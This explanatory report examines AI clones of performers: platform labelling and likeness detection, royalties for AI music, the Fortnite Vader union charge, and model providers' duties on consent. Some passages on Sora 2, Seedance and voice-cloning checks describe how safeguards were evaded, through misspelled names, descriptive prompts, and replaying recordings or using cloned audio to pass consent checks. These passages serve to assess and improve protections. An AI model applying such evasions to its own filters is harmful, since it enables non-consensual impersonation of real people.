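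YouTube also automatically labels videos made with its own AI tools, files that carry C2PA metadata (a type of provenance mark), and anything its software identifies as AI-generated. If the software makes a mistake, the creator can usually remove the label by changing the answer to "No". A dishonest creator can remove a correct label the same way, though YouTube may restore it by hand, remove videos or stop paying creators who consistently fail to declare AI use. Nobody can remove a label that came from YouTube's tools or from C2PA metadata, so a film-maker whose editing software attached the metadata could have a permanent label for a change too small to need one.

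Spotify has voluntary credits for AI use in making music and a separate "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity is a photorealistic, AI-generated human. Artists can declare an AI persona themselves. If they don't, Spotify may review the profile's name and pictures and add a "Likely AI Persona" badge, starting with artists whose audiences have reached a certain size.

A human songwriter who performs behind a generated face may therefore get a badge, while someone who puts her own photograph on entirely generated songs does not. A singer drawn as a cartoon fox does not get one either, because nobody would mistake the fox for a person.

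The table compares the two services. YouTube's rules come from versions dated between April and December 2026, and Spotify's from August.

| | YouTube | Spotify |
|---|---|---|
| Must the uploader declare AI use? | Yes, for realistic content and for music that is the main focus | No, but artists can declare it |
| Who sees the label? | Viewers, on the player or in the description | Listeners, in the song credits or beside the artist's name |
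| Does a copy need the person's consent? | Generally, but YouTube also weighs parody and public interest | Yes for a singer's voice, with exceptions such as some parody |
| Does the platform look for AI itself? | Yes, including copies of enrolled faces and singing voices | It reviews the profiles of artists with larger audiences |
| How does a performer complain? | Through the detection tool or a privacy complaint | Through a legal form |
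| What can the uploader lose? | The video, the channel or some income | The song, or a place in recommendations |

### How YouTube looks for copies of a performer

YouTube developed its likeness detection tool with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and had begun testing it with creators by 2025. In April 2026, YouTube opened the tool to entertainers and their agents, including those without a YouTube channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In May it became available to all creators aged 18 or over, though not in every country, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026).

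To enrol in YouTube's tool, a performer agrees to a biometric search, then submits a government identity document and a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days. YouTube uses the selfie and the performer's own uploads to make a template, a mathematical description of the face. It keeps the template for up to three years after the performer last signs in, or until the performer turns the tool off.

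The software then searches each new upload once for faces that match an enrolled template. It has to examine every face, but YouTube discards the data on people who haven't enrolled. The performer gets a list of possible matches and can filter it by views to deal with the most popular copies first.

The list of matches may include genuine footage, such as a clip that another channel took from one of the performer's own videos. For each match, the performer can ask YouTube to remove the video on privacy grounds, make a copyright request if the video reuses her footage, or archive the match and leave the video online.

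A privacy request to YouTube does not guarantee that a video will be removed. Under its privacy guidelines, YouTube considers whether the copy is realistic, whether other people could identify the performer and whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI. It also considers whether the video is parody, whether it is in the public interest and whether it shows a well-known person doing something sensitive, such as endorsing a product. A fake advertisement using an actress's likeness should therefore be easier to remove than a comedy sketch about her awards speech.

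Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block the video completely. An uploader can object on four grounds: that the person consented, that the video is parody or in the public interest, that it contains no AI alteration, or that the person does not appear in it (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). A claim does not put a strike (YouTube's formal warning) on the uploader's channel.

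#### What the tool misses

YouTube's detection tool scans only new uploads, so if an actress enrols in June, it will not find a fake that someone posted in March. She would have to find that fake herself and file an ordinary privacy complaint. YouTube also warns that the tool, which is still experimental, can miss new fakes.

Close relatives of a dead performer may file a privacy complaint, but they would probably have to find the copies without the tool's help, because the performer can't record the selfie it requires.

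YouTube's likeness detection tool only partly covers voices. In April 2026 it matched only faces, and accounts differ on what changed in September. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an extra layer that makes likeness matches more accurate, while Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, says voice would come later. On 4 December YouTube began introducing a separate tool that detects AI imitations of singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

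Automated detection may still miss an audiobook narrator's cloned voice. If somebody posts a reading in that voice over a picture of the book's cover, the video contains no face to match and no singing. The narrator can file a privacy complaint, but YouTube requires that other people be able to recognise her. Lehrman and Sage, the voice actors who sued Lovo, had colleagues who could confirm that they were recognisable, but a narrator early in her career might not.

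### One cloned song on three platforms

*Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a fake Eminem track called "I'm Back", almost 12 minutes long, spread widely on YouTube in September 2026. Suppose someone generates the music and vocals for a similar song, using the voice of a singer who hasn't agreed to it, and uploads it to YouTube, Spotify and Deezer.

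YouTube requires uploaders to declare AI music. If a song imitates the voice of a singer who has enrolled in YouTube's new voice tool, the tool should find it, and she can ask YouTube to remove it or leave it up. If she leaves it up, only the uploader can earn advertising money from it, even if she would happily have licensed the song. Content ID, YouTube's older system for matching copyrighted recordings, lets rights holders earn money from the videos it finds. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that YouTube may add something similar for voices later.

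If the uploader also passes the channel off as the singer's own, YouTube can remove the whole channel under its *Impersonation policy*, even when the song is labelled as AI.

Spotify's *Music that impersonates another artist's voice* prohibits a song that imitates a singer's voice without her permission, even if the uploader calls it an "AI version" of her or never mentions her name. But Spotify cannot tell whether she licensed her voice, so it waits for her or her representative to find the song and file a claim. She has more control over her own Spotify page, where a feature called Artist Profile Protection lets her review releases before they appear.

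Deezer labels fully AI-generated music and leaves it out of recommendations, according to Flynn. Neither measure depends on the singer's consent, so both would also apply to a song she had generated with a clone of her own voice. A song that used her stolen voice over accompaniment played by human musicians might avoid both measures, because it would not be fully AI-generated.

YouTube may find the song for the singer, Spotify has the clearest rule against it of the three services, and Deezer can reduce the song's audience before she knows it exists. The NO FAKES Act would add a legal duty to remove such copies in the United States.

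### The Velvet Sundown

A complaint system based on identity does not work against a synthetic singer who resembles no real person. In summer 2025 the Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band, gained millions of streams on Spotify within weeks. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that its songs appeared in Spotify's personalised Discover Weekly feeds and on other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Nobody had grounds for an impersonation claim unless a real singer recognised her own voice in the songs.

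That September, Spotify announced stronger rules against voice clones and a new spam filter. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*, the filter targets tactics such as mass uploads, duplicate songs and tracks just long enough to earn royalties. An invented band that released a few albums of ordinary songs would probably have complied with both policies.

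The persona badge addresses this case more directly. The Velvet Sundown used AI-generated band photographs (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*), so a similar project should now qualify for a badge. Spotify would also exclude it from editorial and algorithmic recommendations unless a listener showed interest, for example by following an AI persona.

The band can still reach listeners through other users' playlists, though the badge will appear beside its name. Spotify first reviews artists who already have a certain number of listeners, so a new band may also build an audience before anyone checks it, and The Velvet Sundown took only weeks to build one.

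When Spotify announced the badge, it said that artists may choose how to present themselves, but that listeners dislike finding out that an apparently human artist is invented. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with the recorded music industry, gave Flynn a similar reason for not banning AI music. He said YouTube grew out of user-uploaded videos and is reluctant to exclude a whole category that might find an audience.

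Platforms have good reason to treat clones and invented artists differently, because removing a clone protects the singer without preventing anyone from inventing a new voice. But human musicians also compete with invented bands, and Spotify's badge gives them no say in that.

### Who gets paid for AI music?

That competition is more direct when songs share a pool of subscription money. If a service divides $1 million among songs by number of plays, and AI songs get 5% of the plays, their uploaders receive $50,000 that would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

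In December 2026 YouTube began excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts, though they can still earn advertising money. Musicians who use AI only to help write or produce a song can still earn money from both sources. *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that record industry executives had lobbied for the change for months. Diab, speaking for YouTube, said cheap AI tracks were taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect so far was not significant. He declined to say how much AI music YouTube carries, so outsiders can't check either statement.

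Tidal, a smaller streaming service, went further by announcing in November 2026 that it would ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December. It had already stopped paying royalties on such music. The ban would keep out another act like the Velvet Sundown if Tidal could identify it, but it would also exclude a songwriter who openly generates recordings of her own lyrics if Tidal counts those recordings as fully AI-generated.

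Deezer refuses to pay for fraudulent streams. In a typical fraud, someone uploads many songs and uses software to play them repeatedly to earn royalties. Cheap AI music makes this easier because the fraudster can spread the plays over thousands of songs, so that no song gets enough plays to attract attention.

Spotify discourages fraudsters from spreading false plays over many songs by paying no royalties on songs with fewer than 1,000 streams. A fraudster who spread a million false plays evenly over 10,000 songs would get 100 plays per song and earn nothing. Spreading them over 500 songs would give each song 2,000 plays, which passes the threshold. The rule also denies royalties to a new human singer whose song has 900 genuine plays.

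Spotify's figures suggest how much unwanted music it receives, but not how much of it is AI-generated. In September 2025 Spotify reported deleting more than 75 million "spammy" tracks. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, gave the same total in October 2026, along with another 50 million tracks that Spotify kept out of recommendations. The two totals may refer to the same deletions. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, points out that Spotify has not necessarily deleted the other 50 million.

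### Should platforms trust uploaders or software?

Uploaders know how they made a song or video, but detectors can only infer it from the finished work. A producer, for example, knows that she wrote the melody, generated the drums and cloned a backing singer with permission. Asking uploaders to declare how they made their work also costs the platform very little.

The people with the most to gain from hiding AI use are the least likely to declare it. An invented singer loses Spotify's recommendations if she is declared to be AI-generated. In October YouTube was still telling creators that disclosure would not reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that YouTube now uses disclosures, watermarks and its own software to identify fully AI tracks. A musician who declares such a track could therefore lose subscription income that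 someone who hides it without being caught would keep, as well as any listeners put off by the label.

Spotify says it will not rely on self-disclosure alone, and it can't reasonably do so when artists who disclose AI use lose their place in recommendations. But detection also makes mistakes, and their effect depends on how common AI music is.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 songs, of which 1,000 are fully AI-generated. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human songs. It would flag 950 AI songs and 90 human ones, so about one flagged song in twelve would be human. If only 100 of the songs were AI-generated, a detector with the same error rates would flag 95 AI songs and 99 human ones, so more than half the flagged songs would be human.

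Spotify is likely to wrongly apply its "Likely AI Persona" badge to some singers with heavily processed voices, and its profile reviews could catch musicians whose publicity photographs look too perfect. A beginner who used AI for her portrait because she couldn't afford a photographer is a harder case. She is a real person, which should be grounds for an appeal, but Spotify counts generated profile images among the signs of a persona. The badge stays if she misses the notification.

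Spotify also verifies human artists. Its verified profiles cover more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for, and most belong to independent musicians. But newcomers whom nobody searches for yet may not be verified, and they depend most on recommendations to be discovered.

On YouTube, a mistaken likeness claim can take a whole video offline, while a creator can usually correct a mistaken AI label in a minute. Social Media Today notes that handling these claims gives creators more work and may reduce their earnings. A large channel can assign a dispute to an employee, but someone who makes videos alone has to stop and handle it herself. YouTube has not said how long it will take to review the new disputes.

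The platforms could reduce these harms by requiring stronger evidence for harsher penalties. An uncertain result from a detector may be enough for a label that the creator can correct, but a person should review the case before the platform withholds income or blocks a video. When an uploader says the footage is real and supplies the original file, YouTube could keep the video online with a temporary label while it checks.

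## Is one performer's consent enough when others lose work?

A performer who licenses a digital replica consents only for herself, but the replica can take jobs from actors who agreed to nothing. Her consent is probably enough if the replica mostly does work that nobody would have paid a human for, or replaces only her own sessions. If it takes a lot of paid work from other people, each performer may gain by licensing while performers as a group lose. A growing minority of voice actors report lost jobs in surveys, but the surveys don't show how much money they have lost.

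### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite*. The character answered players in a clone of James Earl Jones's voice, with replies generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Jones, the original voice of Vader, had died the year before. He had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. Disney, which owns the character, published a statement from Jones's family welcoming the project, and Epic Games (2025) thanked his estate.

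Three days later SAG-AFTRA formally accused Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract, of breaking American labour law. It filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that investigates such accusations. SAG-AFTRA (2025) alleges that Llama changed the terms of employment, without notice or bargaining, by using AI voices "to replace bargaining unit work", meaning work that the union negotiates over.

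SAG-AFTRA did not dispute the family's consent, and said in a public statement that it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control replicas. It objected on behalf of the members who had previously imitated Vader in video games. They had earned money by sounding like Jones, though they had no claim to his voice.

Epic did not immediately respond to the charge, according to Newsday. On launch day it had told Game File that *Fortnite* was not among the games SAG-AFTRA was then striking against, and had declined to discuss the costs. *Fortnite*'s exclusion from the strike doesn't rebut the charge, because an employer can have a duty to bargain whether or not there is a strike.

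Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, explains that a company must usually bargain before it replaces union work with automation. Permission from an actor's estate does not remove this duty, but the company is released from it if the union has clearly given up the right to bargain, the contract permits the change, or the two sides have negotiated in good faith and reached deadlock.

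Llama might have argued that the talks were deadlocked, because the games companies had made what they called their final offer on 13 May. But the companies and the union reached a deal less than four weeks later, which suggests that progress was still possible. Epic could also have argued that it had replaced nobody, since no actor could hold live conversations with thousands of players at once. The union would probably answer that Epic would otherwise have hired a sound-alike to record a fixed set of lines.

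The dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported that the union had withdrawn the charge by 31 July, but relied on posts on X that neither side had confirmed. It suggested that the withdrawal was linked to the new games contract, which members had ratified earlier that month.

That contract might not have helped the sound-alikes. Its replica terms mainly protect the performer a company copies, and a replica from an authorised supplier can cost much less than hiring an imitator.

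### How much work have performers lost?

The most direct evidence comes from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a trade association that campaigns on AI. Nearly 15% of voice actors in its 2025 survey said they had lost work to synthetic voices (NAVA, 2025). The figure for 2026 was 21%, according to a press release carried in KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*, whose headline uses the older number.

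NAVA gathered 1,379 responses for *The State of Voiceover* (2026) over a month through social media, Facebook groups for voice actors and its own contact list. It recruited people in much the same way for the 2025 edition, which had 1,305 responses. A six-point difference would rarely arise by chance between random samples of that size, but these people chose to take part, and those angry about AI may have been more eager to answer.

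In its surveys, NAVA asked about actual losses, though some of the answers are guesses. Some clients told respondents that a synthetic voice would replace them, while others stopped sending work. A client who stops calling may have switched to AI, hired someone cheaper or run out of money. But an actor can't report losing a job that a client gave to a clone without holding auditions, so the true share could be higher or lower than 21%.

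The percentages also measure how many people lost work, not how much income they lost, so an actor who lost one $200 job counts as much as one who lost her whole living. "Synthetic voices" includes licensed clones, stolen clones and invented voices, so the figures cannot show how much harm comes from clones made with the performer's consent.

A British survey of illustrators did ask about money. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, reports that 46% of 549 illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. Of those who could estimate their losses, more than half put them at £2,500 or more over the past year. According to the survey's report, a weak economy and shrinking creative budgets had also hurt illustrators. The amounts may be quite different for actors, but NAVA could ask its members the same question.

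Interview research mostly records fears. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) reports on interviews of about an hour each with 20 voice actors, covering contracts, pay and the risks of cloning. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) collects incidents and actors' accounts, including one from a person who said a synthetic voice had "literally replaced my job". It also reports a concern that cloning could devalue human work and strengthen studios' bargaining position even when performers consent. Such accounts help explain how losses might happen, but they don't show how common those losses are.

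Employment figures from Hollywood are more reliable but harder to connect to AI. Duke University reports that Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and that production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. Those figures include camera crews and carpenters. The period includes the 2023 strikes and begins before studios were using cloned actors much.

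An experiment with radio listeners suggests that clients could replace many voice actors with AI without their audiences noticing. Coats (2026), in *Study*, reports that 1,326 weekly listeners rated AI and human voiceovers almost equally when they did not know which was which, but their reactions diverged once they did. The experiment did not measure whether any stations have made the switch.

None of these figures separates audiobook narrators or dubbing actors from other performers. Pay records could give a better answer. Employers contribute to SAG-AFTRA's benefit plans in proportion to members' pay, so the plans could compare earnings from work that clones do well, such as short narration, with earnings from work they do badly. If narration pay fell much faster than pay for the second kind of work after clones became cheap, AI would be a likelier cause than a general slump. The comparison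 would still miss non-union work, where clients can switch to a clone without asking anyone.

### Who is outside the union's protection?

Llama had to bargain because SAG-AFTRA represented people it employed. A company with no union generally has no duty to bargain, so its voice actors could not have brought the Vader charge. Freelancers who agree on a minimum price may also break American antitrust law, which protects bargaining by employees but usually treats independent contractors as competing businesses.

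Epic has since made the technology available to many people outside the union's reach. Carcasole reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that in April 2026 Epic introduced Conversations, a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters with ElevenLabs voices. Many of these creators are hobbyists who could never have hired an actor, but a professional studio could use the same feature to avoid hiring one.

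Performers abroad have still less protection from American contracts. A studio filming a battle in Hungary hires local extras on local terms, so SAG-AFTRA's rule against replacing extras with replicas will generally not apply to them. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a catalogue of harms from speech generators, includes a 2023 press report that foreign cloning companies were leaving Latin American voice actors without work. Even if everyone whose voice those companies sold had consented, the actors who lost work would have had no part in the agreement.

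### The case for ordinary competition

An actress who wins a role takes it from everyone else who auditioned, but she is not expected to ask their permission. Older technologies have also redistributed voice work without performers voting on it. Fox (2026), in *NAVA President Tim Friedlander on the Future of Voice Acting*, points to online casting and home studios, which made where an actor lived matter much less. Friedlander expects AI to be disruptive but does not expect it to end human performance.

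On this view, a licensed voice is one more competitor, and customers benefit from lower prices. When ElevenLabs opened its celebrity marketplace, Michael Caine, who licenses his voice there, said it was "not about replacing voices" but about "opening doors for new storytellers everywhere", PYMNTS reports. Many self-published books have no audiobook, and their authors can now afford a recording, which supports his claim. Hobbyists who build games in *Fortnite* are another example.

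A home studio let an actor in Idaho compete for more jobs, but she still had to record each one herself. Once her week was full, the next job went to someone else. Clones don't have this limit, so a single licence can supply a whole market.

That difference matters because clones pay so much less than sessions. At the rates compared earlier, a clone on ElevenLabs earns its owner about 54 cents for a script that would earn $563 in a union session. Voice actors as a group therefore lose money if more than about one in a thousand clone-read scripts replaces a union session. If the lost job was a non-union one paying $100, the threshold is about one in 185. Even if 99% of the scripts clones read were new work, for every thousand scripts performers would earn $540 from the clones and lose ten union sessions worth $5,630.

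Competition could still be worthwhile for society. An author who saves thousands of dollars on a recording benefits, and so do her listeners. Societies regularly accept job losses in exchange for cheaper goods. But those benefits don't show that the people who lose work consented. A company that calls its voices "ethically sourced" has made agreements only with the people it copied.

### The case for collective rules

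Performers can each make a sensible choice and still all end up worse off. Imagine 100 voice actors who each earn $40,000 a year from live work. A company offers each actor $6,000 a year for a clone. Each clone reduces every actor's live earnings by $200 a year, including its owner's.

| | If she alone licenses | If all 100 license |
|---|---|---|
| Her licence income | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Her lost live work | $200 | $20,000 |
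| Change in her income | $5,800 more | $14,000 less |

Each performer does better by licensing, whatever the others decide, because refusing would save her only $200. Everyone therefore signs and ends up with $26,000. Consent has failed to protect them even though no company forced or deceived anyone.

The result depends on how much each clone costs actors, which is why the missing evidence on earnings matters so much. If each clone took only $50 from every actor, all 100 could license and each would be $1,000 better off. A union that banned clones would then leave its members poorer.

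It also matters whose work a clone replaces. If it mainly takes jobs from the performer it copies, she bears the loss herself and can weigh it before she signs. *AI“偷”走我的声音* (赖 and 张, 2026) describes a Chinese voice actor, Shen Anyu, whose orders and income fell sharply after people cloned his voice without permission. A platform offered to buy the rights for a single payment. He refused after his wife objected, because he expected the copies to leave him with no work.

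Victoria Lynn Carroll, the voice actor in Royle's report, made the opposite choice and let her voice be cloned because she expected to lose work to AI either way. The actors in the example reason the same way, though she earns enough from her clones that she may have come out ahead. In NAVA's 2025 survey, 60% of respondents were open to having a synthetic version of their voice, so a client refused by one actor can probably find another who will agree.

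The effect on other performers is especially clear in children's roles. Knapp (2026) reports in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts* that more than 900 people in the UK signed an open letter in June 2026 condemning AI clauses in child voice actors' contracts. A long-running cartoon normally has to recast a child's role when the actor's voice changes. If one family consents to a replica of their child's voice, the character can keep that voice for decades, and the children who would have had the part later never get an audition.

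Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, argues in Swezey's report that collective bargaining has been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. He has an interest in saying so, but he is right about speed. American actors have had contract terms on replicas since 2023, while Congress has not yet passed a law.

A collective minimum price stops a company from buying clones for less than the work they displace. SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Narrativ, for example, sets a minimum price. A performer still chooses whether to license her clone, but she can't undercut her colleagues by charging less than the minimum.

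Customers can avoid a union's minimum prices by going elsewhere. Narrativ is much smaller than ElevenLabs, which has no union minimum. Competition from other human performers causes the same problem. During the games strike, the Chinese company HoYoverse, which had no agreement with the union, recast several actors who refused to work. Some voice actors urged SAG-AFTRA to settle, saying that large games companies were already looking for performers outside the United States. Minimum prices work best where a client needs something that only union members supply, such as a well-known cast.

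Even a high minimum payment may not go to the person who loses work. If Epic had paid Jones's estate exactly what a sound-alike would have earned, Epic would have had no financial reason to prefer the clone, but the sound-alike would still have lost the job. When an advertiser uses an invented performer, the commercials contract comes closer to helping people like the sound-alike, because the payment goes into the shared benefit plans. The "Tilly tax" would have applied a similar idea to film.

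The union could ask for the same when a replica does work that the person copied would not have done in person. A living actress whose clone finishes her own scenes would keep the whole fee. When a clone of a dead actor takes a role, or a marketplace voice does more jobs than any human could, the employer would owe an extra contribution to the benefit plans. That would make a replica more expensive than a human in those cases and discourage some projects that harm nobody. It would also not apply to the *Fortnite* creators or anyone else without a union contract. The NO FAKES Act would not fill that gap, because it would give rights only to the person copied.

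## What does a model provider owe performers?

Most duties that protect performers fall on the producer who uses a replica, the advertiser who pays for it or the platform that carries it. The law requires much less of the model provider. The EU makes providers mark their output so that software can recognise it as synthetic, and a provider that sells copies of particular people, as Lovo allegedly did, may be liable for them. Otherwise, performers depend mainly on the provider's contracts and policies, which it can change or fail to enforce.

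### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with sound, by invitation in autumn 2025. From the start, its policy required people to opt in before anyone could generate their voice or likeness. Some users still generated videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not agreed and received no payment. He alerted his union, which issued a joint statement on 20 October with OpenAI, Cranston, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association.

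SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the other parties said in their joint statement that OpenAI regretted "unintentional generations" and had strengthened its guardrails, the filters that stop a model from producing forbidden material. They said performers would have the right to decide whether and how Sora simulated them, and OpenAI would respond "expeditiously" to complaints. They all endorsed the NO FAKES Act.

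They did not explain what OpenAI had changed in the software, set a deadline for answering complaints or arrange outside testing of the new filters. They also did not mention payment for clips users had already made. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised rights holders a share of revenue, but the details were still unclear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*.

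Cranston had a union and a major agency to help him, but most performers would struggle even to find the copies. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told NPR (2025) that rights holders could not feasibly track down every use of their material. An opt-in rule avoids this problem by making the provider block copies made without consent, but only if the provider's filters work, and Sora's did not at launch.

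On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power on other products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the planned closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API, which lets other companies build on the model.

Closing Sora could not remove clips people had already saved or posted elsewhere. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished part of *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), highlighted criticism that people harmed by the app had no redress. The joint statement was about Sora 2, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would owe performers the same things in a later video product.

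### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes how the Irish film-maker Ruairi Robinson typed a two-line prompt and got a realistic 15-second clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. SAG-AFTRA said the model disregarded "basic principles of consent", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company (Axios, *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*, 2026).

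In March, ByteDance began a limited international release of Seedance 2.0 through its video editor, CapCut, with new safeguards. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the model would no longer generate video from pictures or footage containing real faces. This restriction would stop an actress who wanted to make a replica of herself, but would not by itself have stopped Robinson, who had typed his request. Testers found that creative prompts could still produce characters who strongly evoked a real person. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that the safeguards might not cover people who reached the model through other companies' services.

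In August, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed a memorandum of understanding, which MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) describes as a commitment to keep cooperating on protections for copyrighted films and television. Research reported in Deadline's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* found that the next version, Seedance 2.5, blocked attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property.

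Copyright protects characters such as Darth Vader but not an actor's face, so the studios' agreement does not necessarily help performers. A filter built to satisfy Disney may also block Tom Cruise, since studios care about their stars, but the provider has little reason to block a supporting actor whom no studio has complained about. OpenAI at least reached its agreement with the performers' own representatives.

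### The voice called Sky

A provider can also face a complaint about a voice it did not clone. In September 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, including one called Sky. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes a casting call that drew over 400 submissions. The company says it paid the five actors above top-of-market rates and would keep paying them for as long as it used their voices.

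That same month, Altman asked Scarlett Johansson to become a sixth voice, and she declined. He approached her again on 10 May 2024. Three days later OpenAI introduced a more expressive ChatGPT, and Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an artificial companion. Many listeners thought Sky sounded like Johansson. In a statement to Fortune (2024) and other outlets, she said OpenAI "reluctantly" withdrew the voice after her lawyers asked how the company had created it.

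The casting records support OpenAI's denial that it copied Scarlett Johansson's voice. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* reports that another actress supplied the Sky voice and that her natural voice sounds identical to it. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film *Her* to the actress. Johansson might still have had a claim like Bette Midler's if OpenAI had picked the actress for the resemblance. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) noted that nobody outside the company knew whether Altman had privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration.

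The actress who voiced Sky also lost out when OpenAI stopped using her natural voice because it resembled a more famous one. If she was paid only while OpenAI used the voice, she may have lost income too.

### Whose recordings trained the model?

A provider can legally use recordings without the performers' agreement, because a studio or label usually owns the recordings and can license them. American courts have not settled when developers may train on unlicensed recordings. Even if the owners win these cases, performers may not receive any of the money.

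The training terms in union contracts mostly restrict the companies that sell recordings, not the model providers that buy them. Ethovox is an exception because it signed directly with the union and agreed to pay every contributor.

Other providers could adopt part of this as a purchasing policy and refuse recordings unless the seller shows that the performers agreed to training. They would lose access to some material, because the owner of a television series from 1995 might have to trace hundreds of actors, some of them dead, before it could sell any episodes. The case for the policy is moral, since no general American law requires the performers' consent.

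Paying the actors whose voices users hear leaves open what a provider owes the other people whose speech trained the model. OpenAI's account of its casting covers five actors, but a general speech model usually learns from many more speakers than the few whose voices a company offers.

### How can a provider check that the speaker agreed?

A provider whose model can clone anyone has to decide whom its customers may clone. ElevenLabs uses a live voice check for its professional clones, which it makes by training a model further on a performer's recordings. The performer reads aloud a line shown on the website, and software compares her voice with the one in the uploaded recordings. An impostor who has only her old interviews can't easily produce a recording of her saying that line.

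ElevenLabs' voice verification check can reject the voice's real owner. The company's *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* advises people to match the sound and speaking style of their uploads, avoid background noise and read each line only once. A narrator who uploads studio recordings and then verifies her voice on a laptop in her kitchen might fail. If she uses up her attempts, she can wait 24 hours or ask the company's staff to look into it.

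Checks can also accept the wrong person. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it assessed lacked basic safeguards. According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box saying they had permission. Resemble AI required live audio, but the testers got past it by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a specific spoken consent statement, which an impostor could fake only by cloning the voice with another service.

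Impostors can now easily imitate a performer's voice, since a freely available model such as Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The clone can read any sentence that a voice check displays. To catch it, the provider would also have to detect synthetic speech, and detectors make mistakes.

The finding about ElevenLabs probably concerned its instant clones, which are made from less than two minutes of audio and are available immediately. Someone trying to steal a voice would choose the service without the live check, so a provider that takes consent seriously should apply the same check to every kind of clone it offers.

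Even a perfect voice check proves only that the right person spoke. Linnea Sage recorded the scripts that Lovo bought from her on Fiverr, but she thought they were for internal tests. A recording of her reading a sentence such as "I agree that this company may clone my voice and sell it to its customers" would be much better evidence of what she had accepted. Estates need a separate procedure based on documents, because a dead performer can't record a statement.

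No general American law requires these checks, and the NO FAKES Act would not either. It would penalise toolmakers only in narrower cases, such as building or marketing a product for unauthorised copying of specific people. A provider's own policy is therefore a performer's main protection here.

### Can a provider block a name or a face?

The simplest filter blocks prompts that contain a protected person's name. A user can get around it with a misspelling, or by asking for "the chemistry teacher from *Breaking Bad*". Blocking that phrase would still leave thousands of other descriptions, so the provider also needs to check the model's output.

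To avoid copying someone's likeness, software can compare the faces in each generated clip with templates of protected people and withhold any clip that matches. This is difficult under an opt-in policy, because the provider has to recognise performers who never signed up, and it has no template for someone it has never heard of. It could build templates from public photographs, but that would mean collecting people's biometric data without asking them. It could instead invite performers to enrol, but those who didn't would be unprotected, as they are under an opt-out system.

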